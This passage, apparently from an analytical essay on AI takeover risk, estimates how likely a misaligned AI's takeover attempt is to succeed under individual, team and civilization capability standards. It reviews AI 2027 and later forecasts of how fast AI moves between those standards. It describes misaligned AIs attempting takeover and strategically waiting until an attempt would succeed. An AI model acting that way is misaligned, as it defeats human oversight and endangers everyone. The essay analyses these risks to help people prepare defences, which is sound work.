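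The assumption about success is too simple. The 20% chance of an attempt consists of 10% for an AI that meets only the individual standard, 5% for one that meets the individual and team standards, and 5% for one that meets all three. On the undecided view, these attempts succeed 20%, 60% and 100% of the time, which again gives a total of 10%. But even an AI that outperformed civilization at every task might fail because it was unlucky or had too few machines at the start. If it succeeded only 80% of the time, the total would be 9%.

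The example also ignores the effect of each attempt on later ones. Carlsmith expects that a serious but contained failure would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, so a weak AI that tried too early could make it harder for a stronger one to succeed. He also notes that an AI that understands strategy well is less likely to make an attempt that will probably fail. People might therefore get fewer warnings than they would expect from the number of misaligned AIs.

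### Why the time between standards matters

The three chances would be much closer together if AI passed all three standards within a few months, because people would have little extra time to prepare. Suppose the chance for the individual standard is still 20%, and protections that aren't ready have a 30% chance of becoming ready each further year. If AI takes two years to get from each standard to the next, the chances for the team and civilization standards are 9.8% and 4.8%, almost the same as in the example.

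| Time from each standard to the next | Risk on the undecided view | Risk if probably civilization | Risk if probably individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| 1 year | 14% | 11% | 17% |
| 2 years | 10% | 6% | 15% |
| 5 years | 6% | 1% | 13% |

With a gap of three months, the three people nearly agree, as their estimates all move towards the high figure of 20%. The speed of progress matters most for the estimate of someone who thinks that a takeover requires the civilization standard. That estimate rises from 1% to 17% as the gap shrinks from five years to three months. The estimate of the person who thinks the individual standard is probably enough rises only from 13% to 19%.

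This depends on people using the time well. If they never built protections, a longer gap would delay a takeover without preventing it. If AI helped build them, the yearly chance might be much higher than 30%, but only if that AI was loyal.

### AI 2027's forecast of the gap

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 project, estimates how quickly AI could go from replacing programmers to superintelligence. It starts from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and estimates when three further milestones would follow. For each step, it first estimates how long human researchers would need without help from AI and with a fixed supply of computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

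| Milestone | Central date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed of progress with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding work of the best human coder | March 2027 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the job of the best human AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best at AI research | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
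| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best at every cognitive task | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

In the second step, for example, 19 years of research takes about nine months at 25 times the usual speed and about four weeks at 250 times. The speed rises between the two milestones, so the forecast of four months lies between those figures. Altogether, about 118 years of human research takes 13 months.

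The first speed-up is much smaller than the improvement in coding, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100 times. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose what to try next. Later speed-ups are larger because AI would take over those choices too.

All four milestones compare AI with the best individual, but the first three also explicitly require many copies. For an AI to count as a superhuman coder, a company must be able to run 30 copies of it per researcher using 5% of the company's computing power, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A company with 500 researchers would have 15,000 copies doing the work of 450,000 top coders, if dividing the work caused no losses. An AI that just reached this milestone would probably also meet the team standard on coding work that can be divided.

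The central dates look more precise than they are. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Their 80% interval for how long the last step would take humans working without AI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* accepts that AI will speed up research but calls a 2,500-fold speed-up "colossal" and asks what the AI would do to achieve it. The critique also concedes that a superintelligence would have better ideas about this than any person, so a person's failure to think of a method isn't strong evidence that none exists.

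### Later estimates and the evidence from 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a slower one. The new model starts with an "automated coder" that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, which is a weak team standard in one field. Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three years, leaving a 40% chance that it would take longer or never arrive. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, just over three years apart.

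Much of the disagreement is about whether each improvement makes the next one faster. Suppose AI takes six months to double the speed of research for the first time. Five doublings would take about 17 months if each took 30% less time than the one before, but nearly four years if each took 20% longer. The AI 2027 forecast assumed roughly the first pattern. The later model's central case follows the second if improvement comes only from choosing better experiments, though more computing power would also help. The doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations.

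The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update describes this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One reader of the project's blog objected that labour laws make layoffs a terrible measure, and suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. By 10 November, the project had published an update whose title described the "intelligence explosion" as now likely in 2027 after all.

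In the December model, an earlier superhuman coder often comes with a shorter gap, though it doesn't have to. Doublings shortened at least as quickly as in AI 2027 in 17% of all simulations, and in about 35% of those where the coder arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure this connection is right, because companies would have much more computing power if the coder arrived later, which might make the following steps extremely fast.

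The measurements from 2026 are mixed. METR's researchers found that AI development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years, well below the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder. Second Thoughts cites the AI Futures team's own scorecard, in which AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted by then. One AI 2027 author replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the speed of research is much more relevant here because it determines how soon one milestone follows another.

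Experts have also underestimated recent progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This is a good reason to doubt the experts' later dates for AI that outperforms professionals, but it is weaker evidence about how soon afterwards AI would beat a large organisation.

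Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, written in November 2026 after METR's report, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and calls losing control of the future that year possible but unlikely. Zvi therefore treats the arrival of a very capable AI separately from a takeover. He reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause in development. If Christiano is right, there would be hardly any time to prepare between AI meeting one standard and meeting the next.

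None of these forecasts gives a date for when AI will surpass all of human civilization. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence by comparing it with individuals. At virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. An AI that meets this definition might choose military strategy better than all of humanity but still produce far fewer chips than humanity's factories. Lifland says hardware research and production take longer to speed up than software, though he thinks a year might be enough to make a substantial difference.

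The gap could therefore be months for a takeover that relies mainly on hacking and persuasion, and years for one that needs robots and chip factories. A gap of years would give developers and governments time to treat the first AI to beat the best individuals at hacking or strategy as a warning, test it against expert teams and improve their defences. If the gap is three months, they would need most of those defences working before that AI existed.
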